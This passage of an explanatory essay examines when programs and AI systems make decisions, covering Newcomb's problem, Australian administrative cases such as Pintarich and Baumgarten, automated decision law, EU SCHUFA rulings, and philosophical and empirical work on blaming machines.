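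This solution wouldn't help with Newcomb's problem, since an agent that wants only money would still take both boxes. Schwarz replies that such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That is a good answer for people but a weaker one for programs. Yudkowsky and Soares note that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, and that programmers may base their actions on what they expect a system to do.

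Much of this dispute disappears once we separate criticism of an agent's design from criticism of its act. Programs that take one box win much more on average, which is strong evidence in favour of their design. But when programs face the same box contents, those that take both boxes win more, which favours taking both as an act. Schwarz himself allows that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory.

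But some disagreement remains, most clearly when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the program's camera shows that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares still say that it should leave the $1,000, because programs inclined to take both boxes will nearly always find the million-dollar box empty. This is an excellent reason to build a program without that inclination, but it is much less clear why it gives this program, which can already see the million, a reason to leave the $1,000.

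The causal reading might be the right standard for judging acts even if agents do better by using another procedure. Its critics would answer that a theory can't be the right account of rational choice if, by its own standard, its followers should stop using it. That doesn't follow, because a standard for judging acts need not be a procedure for choosing them. An insomniac may sleep better by not trying to sleep, but we still judge the method by whether it brings sleep.

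### A program that can read its own code

The functional reading has another problem, which is worse for programs than for people. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function, like addition. If the function outputs "both boxes" for a certain input, it couldn't have output "closed box only", so asking what would happen if it did means considering one of Salamon's impossible worlds. They say the main drawback of their view, compared with the causal one, is that there is no satisfactory theory of impossible suppositions.

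Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the supposition is often harmless. "The winner of the race might have been French" can be true even if the actual winner is a Swede who could never have been French, because someone else might have won. Similarly, "the program's algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm the program runs. The program might have run a different one, so it is possible that its algorithm takes one box. The supposition is impossible only if the phrase means the specific algorithm that the program actually runs.

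Kocurek thinks the harmless meaning is probably enough to get functional decision theory's answer to Newcomb's problem. It also works for people, who seldom know what algorithm they follow. But a program may be able to read its source code. If it is certain which algorithm it runs, and stays certain while imagining a different output, it has to reason about an impossibility.

Schwarz doubts that the program could do so coherently, because its probabilities may break the ordinary rules if it keeps its knowledge of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts arithmetic. Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, replies by distinguishing the symbols the program uses from those we use to describe it. The program could explore an impossible supposition by reinterpreting its own symbols, while our description of its probabilities still obeyed the rules. The problem therefore looks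 solvable, but Kocurek's solution is incomplete because, as he admits, it leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which methods work best in typical situations.

His distinction also clarifies what critics mean when they say a program should have taken one box. They may mean that it should have run a different algorithm, which is a criticism of its design. Or they may mean that its algorithm gave the wrong output, which can be true even though the algorithm couldn't have given any other. A calculator with faulty code that displays 5 for 2 + 2 has made an error, because the rules of addition provide a standard independent of what it displays. In Newcomb's problem, however, people don't agree on the standard.

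### Who was irrational?

Suppose a program uses the evidential reading and correctly calculates 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, but an error in its last line of code makes it pick the option with the lower number. Under the abstract definition, it made a decision, because it considered two actions, forecast their results and chose based on those forecasts. The decision was irrational by the program's own standard, whatever the right answer to Newcomb's problem is.

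The definition doesn't cover every fault. If the error had made the program ignore its forecasts and always take both boxes, the program wouldn't have made a decision, so it couldn't have made an irrational one. The criticism would then apply to its code or to whoever wrote it.

Under the deliberation requirement, a program that doesn't deliberate makes no decision in either case. It malfunctions, like a watch that runs slow. Only the designer can be irrational, for example by building a program to take both boxes while knowing that a reliable predictor will examine it first. This is a natural way to talk about simple programs, whose behavior their engineers can mostly foresee.

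This view works less well for trained systems. Fable's developers probably never considered whether it should repeat a particular experiment. If they trained it with reasonable care, then on this view nobody was irrational, even if the model had time to check a doubtful result but relied on it unchecked. We would call the same omission poor judgement in a human researcher. A defender of the requirement can call it a defect in the model instead, but would still have to explain the defect in the same terms, by saying that the model had another option, its evidence favoured that option, and it chose badly. Blame is a separate question, since an irrational choice may harm nobody.

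## Blame and legal effect when no human deliberated

Some legal rights depend on whether an official has made a decision, and computers have made that harder to tell. In the leading Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court considered a letter that a tax officer had sent without reading.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. According to his notes, Celantano told Pintarich by phone to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

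Celantano entered some details into one of the office's hundreds of letter templates, and the system produced and sent a letter. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. The office kept considering his request, refused most of it in May 2015 and demanded another $344,604.90. A year later it waived part of the interest.

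Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, so it couldn't decide the matter again. Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, rejected this. They agreed that the letter naturally read as an offer to settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward sign of that conclusion. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest. He also wrongly believed that he wasn't allowed to waive more than $75,000.

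The trial judge said that a decision required deliberation, assessment or analysis, but the appeal judges required only that an official reach a conclusion by some mental process. Under their test, an officer who glanced at the file and waived the interest on a hunch would probably have made a decision, though perhaps an unlawful one.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

The third judge, Kerr, thought that the office couldn't disown the letter. He looked at whether the officer's act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, and the recipient could safely ignore it. Kerr pointed out that a court order is still a decision even if it contains a slip the judge never intended. The result would have been the same if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's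 error.

Kerr was also concerned more broadly that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and that people became involved only when somebody asked for a review. He wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static" and must allow for decisions made without human mental input. The majority thought a mix-up like Pintarich's was unlikely to happen very often. Kerr doubted this, as does Huggins (2018) in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*. Huggins cites a journalist's count of 29 legal provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that expressly let computers make decisions. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

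Kerr's argument about fairness is strong, since neither Pintarich nor his bank could have known what was in Celantano's mind. His point about machines is harder to apply to this case, because the template only put figures into ready-made sentences. No person or program compared waiving the interest with charging it, so by the abstract definition there was no decision about the interest either. That definition and the majority's test would differ only for a program that handled the request itself, for example by reading the taxpayer's file, estimating what would follow from waiving the interest and from charging it, and picking one. *Pintarich* doesn't settle what a court should say about such a program.

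The case also leaves open whether the letter could have bound the tax office without being a decision. Pintarich might have relied on contract, or on estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has acted on. But he raised these arguments only on appeal, and all three judges refused to consider them, mainly because the office would have brought different evidence at the trial if he had raised them there. Kerr nevertheless thought the arguments might have some merit.

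### What the official meant

Later Australian cases have paid more attention to what officials do than to what they have in mind. In a 2022 case, for example, a health regulator had emailed her staff that she had decided to review a doctor's services, but the court held that she made the decision only when she notified the doctor.

In *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia held that an officer's intention was relevant to what kind of decision she had made but didn't determine it. The officer, who worked for the online safety regulator, had concluded that a post on X by Celine Baumgarten didn't meet the legal definition of cyber-abuse, so she meant to send the company only an informal alert. The regulator sent a few hundred such alerts a year, compared with three or four formal removal notices. But the officer used X's portal for legal requests, and X hid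 the post from Australian users. A tribunal treated the alert as a removal notice, which meant that Baumgarten could have it reviewed, and the court upheld the tribunal's decision.

The judges had no doubt that this officer had thought about the matter and decided *something*, so the case doesn't show that officials' thoughts no longer matter. Two of them mentioned Kerr's remarks about machines and said that they didn't need to discuss them. The third, Horan, explained why the result differed from *Pintarich*. Pintarich had to show that the office had actually used its power, since otherwise it could still use it later. Baumgarten needed only a *purported* decision, one that appeared to use a legal power, validly or not, because the tribunal exists to correct invalid decisions too. The law firm Moray & Agnew's *Actions speak louder than intent* nevertheless finds the two cases hard to reconcile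 and recommends treating *Pintarich* with caution.

Horan's explanation seems right to the extent that the same word can require a mental process for one legal purpose and not for another. In an earlier case, for example, two organisations wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach in Western Australia on the same day, and the council gave one of them a permit. A court held that by doing so the council had decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had thought about the refusal. The refused organisation could then ask for a review.

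### Naming a human decider

A parliament can avoid the problem by specifying in law whose decision a computer's output is. Kerr mentioned the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a program's decisions as those of a government agency. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a guide for officials who instruct the drafters of federal laws, advises that any law permitting automated decisions must also specify who is ultimately responsible. The usual wording is that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" that person, often a minister or agency head. The Office's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) states that a system can make a decision under legislation only if that legislation expressly authorises it to do so. The note also covers laws that let an official replace the system's decision.

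Such a law settles the legal effect but not the philosophical question. If a program refuses ten thousand claims, the law may treat the head of the agency as having refused them all, even though she considered none of them. This fiction is useful because it gives every claimant a named person to challenge. It also fits Bergstra's definition of a decision as an event with a product, since the claimant is concerned with where the refusal got its authority.

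The fiction is easier to accept when the program only does arithmetic. In May 2026 the Australian government introduced a bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. One measure permitted automated decisions, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The University of Technology Sydney (2026) objected that the bill expressly covered decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgement, such as what support a person needs. It did not object to automating a complicated calculation, but thought it more dangerous to automate a decision that has no single right answer. This distinction is close to Weizenbaum's contrast between calculation and judgment.

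According to Barlow, in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, the bill as introduced even extended to forming a state of mind. If so, its drafters dealt directly with the majority's test in *Pintarich* by letting a computer do what the test had reserved for a person.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (July 2026) still lists automated decision-making among the bill's measures, along with "protections and requirements" on how the scheme may use it. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The government's final amendments dealt mostly with fraud, eligibility and funding, and none was about automation (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to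 the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026).

Much of the opposition stems from Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 Australians as owing the government money. A royal commission found it unlawful in 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*, the commission also called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead work on the framework.

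Less than three weeks after the disability bill passed, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. But *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's page, reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill, because it is developing its own safeguards.

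### A credit score as a decision

European data protection law presupposes that a decision can be made without human thought. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. If a decision required human thought, the article would protect people from something that couldn't occur.

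The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

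The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. One reason was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

Under the abstract definition, this score is a forecast rather than a decision, because SCHUFA's program predicts whether someone will repay but doesn't compare lending with refusing. The deliberation requirement would exclude it too. The Court therefore uses "decision" more broadly than either allows, with good reason, because a person can need protection from a forecast that others act on almost automatically.

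In February 2025 the Court ruled that such a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court said that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An explanation of this kind identifies what made the difference to the score, but it doesn't imply that the program treated anything as a reason, as Pettit's deliberator does.

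### Can a program be a moral agent?

In Australia the nominated official is responsible for the decision, and in Europe the company that uses the data is responsible. None of these rules makes the computer itself answerable. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether a program could deserve moral blame.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind. To be an agent, a system must interact with its surroundings, so that each can affect the other. It must also be autonomous, meaning that it can change its internal state without an outside prompt, and adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Like Abel and colleagues, Floridi and Sanders think that whether a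 system is an agent depends on which of its features an observer considers. For example, a program that seems adaptable from outside may seem to follow fixed rules to someone reading its code.

Floridi and Sanders describe two agents treating a patient. Both respond to new information, could have acted differently, and can improve their general approach. One kills the patient and the other cures her. Most people would call both moral agents, until they learn that one is a human and the other is a program. Floridi and Sanders think this discovery shouldn't change the verdict.

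Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, which makes their claim that a program can be a moral agent less radical than it sounds. In their view, an agent is accountable for an action if it is the source of that action, but praise and blame are appropriate only if it is also responsible. A program that harms people can be accountable, and the right response is to modify it, disconnect it or delete it. They also call a dog a moral agent when it is the source of a good action. A chess program with fixed rules would fail their third condition for agency, adaptability, although it makes decisions by the abstract definition.

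In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), Kenneth Himma argues that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules. He argues that all of these abilities require consciousness. He also thinks it makes little sense to praise or punish something that has no conscious states, however well it calculates.

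In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz gives a more specific reason for requiring feeling, which is that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it. She compares algorithms to zombies, imaginary beings that act just like people but experience nothing. A program might have a list of values, each with a number for its importance, but in her view something that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

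People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to hurt others. Véliz could reply that they know other kinds of suffering, such as grief or fear. This is reasonable, but it makes it less clear how much experience, and what kind, moral understanding needs. Someone who thinks that responding correctly to moral reasons is enough would say that no experience of suffering is needed.

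### Whom people blame

Many people are willing to blame machines. Peter Kahn and colleagues tested this in 2012 by having 40 students play a game with Robovie, a humanoid robot. At the end, Robovie wrongly told each student that they had not done well enough to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot morally accountable to some degree, though less than they would have held a person and more than a vending machine. A hidden operator was actually controlling Robovie.

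Most later studies have used written stories. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues described a military dilemma in which launching a missile at a terrorist compound would endanger a child, while cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. When the story was about an AI system, 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about it, compared with 51 per cent when it was about an autonomous drone. Over 80 per cent of these participants said that the agent should launch the missile, whether it was a human pilot or a machine. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the choice.

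Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) told 513 people about a person, an organisation or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants gave all three fairly similar amounts of blame, and were about as willing to say that the robot knew of the risk as that the person or organisation did. When given the option of saying that the robot "knew" only in a figurative sense, they mostly declined. They blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may not want to excuse the humans behind the robot.

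The answer also depends on what researchers mean by responsibility. Gabriel Lima and colleagues ran two experiments on bail decisions in 2021, with 200 people in each. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar extent for the same task, but assigned humans more responsibility for doing it properly in future. In another project, with 3,559 participants, Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't attribute mental states to those agents. Participants also doubted that punishment would deter anyone or give the wrongdoer what it deserved.

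Research on free will is similarly divided. Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Malle (2014) asked about a range of agents, including robots. They found that people's judgements about free will and blame depended largely on whether they thought an agent could choose, and hardly at all on whether they thought it had a soul. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, found that people associated free will with the capacity to feel emotions.

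These studies show that ordinary ideas of blame are broad enough to include machines, but they are weak evidence that machines deserve it. People also get angry at objects that don't deserve blame, such as printers. Participants had no stake in the number they marked on a blame scale, and most of the robots were fictional, so participants had to guess what went on inside them.

### Deciding without deserving blame

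A four-year-old hides her father's car keys because she expects that he will then stay at home. She has made a decision, since she considered hiding the keys, predicted the result and chose it over doing nothing. If her father misses an important flight, nobody thinks she deserves as much blame as an adult would. She doesn't yet understand enough about other people's interests to be fully responsible for her decision.

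Himma and Véliz set conditions for blame that the abstract definition of a decision doesn't include. One can therefore consistently hold that a navigation program decided to send a driver down a flooded road and that blaming the program would be silly. Whether an agent made a decision and whether it is to blame would remain separate questions even if decisions required deliberation. A swindler may weigh his reasons carefully, but if he couldn't grasp why cheating people is wrong, some philosophers would doubt that he was fully to blame.

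Blame can also fall on people who didn't make the decision. Celantano never decided to waive Pintarich's interest, but he can fairly be criticised for sending a letter he hadn't read. The officials who gave him a template containing a misleading sentence may deserve more of the criticism.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility. If the makers can't predict or control what such a machine will do, it seems unfair to hold them responsible, and there may be nobody else to hold responsible. But unpredictability can itself be a reason to hold people responsible for releasing something, as when someone lets an untrained dog off its lead beside a busy road. If everyone involved took reasonable care, though, perhaps nobody is to blame.

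The injured person may still be owed something. Under strict liability, a manufacturer that wasn't careless may still have to pay for the harm a defective product causes. The tax office did something a little like this for Pintarich in 2016, when it waived part of his interest partly because the letter had led him to borrow the money. It still denied that anyone had decided to settle his debt for that sum.
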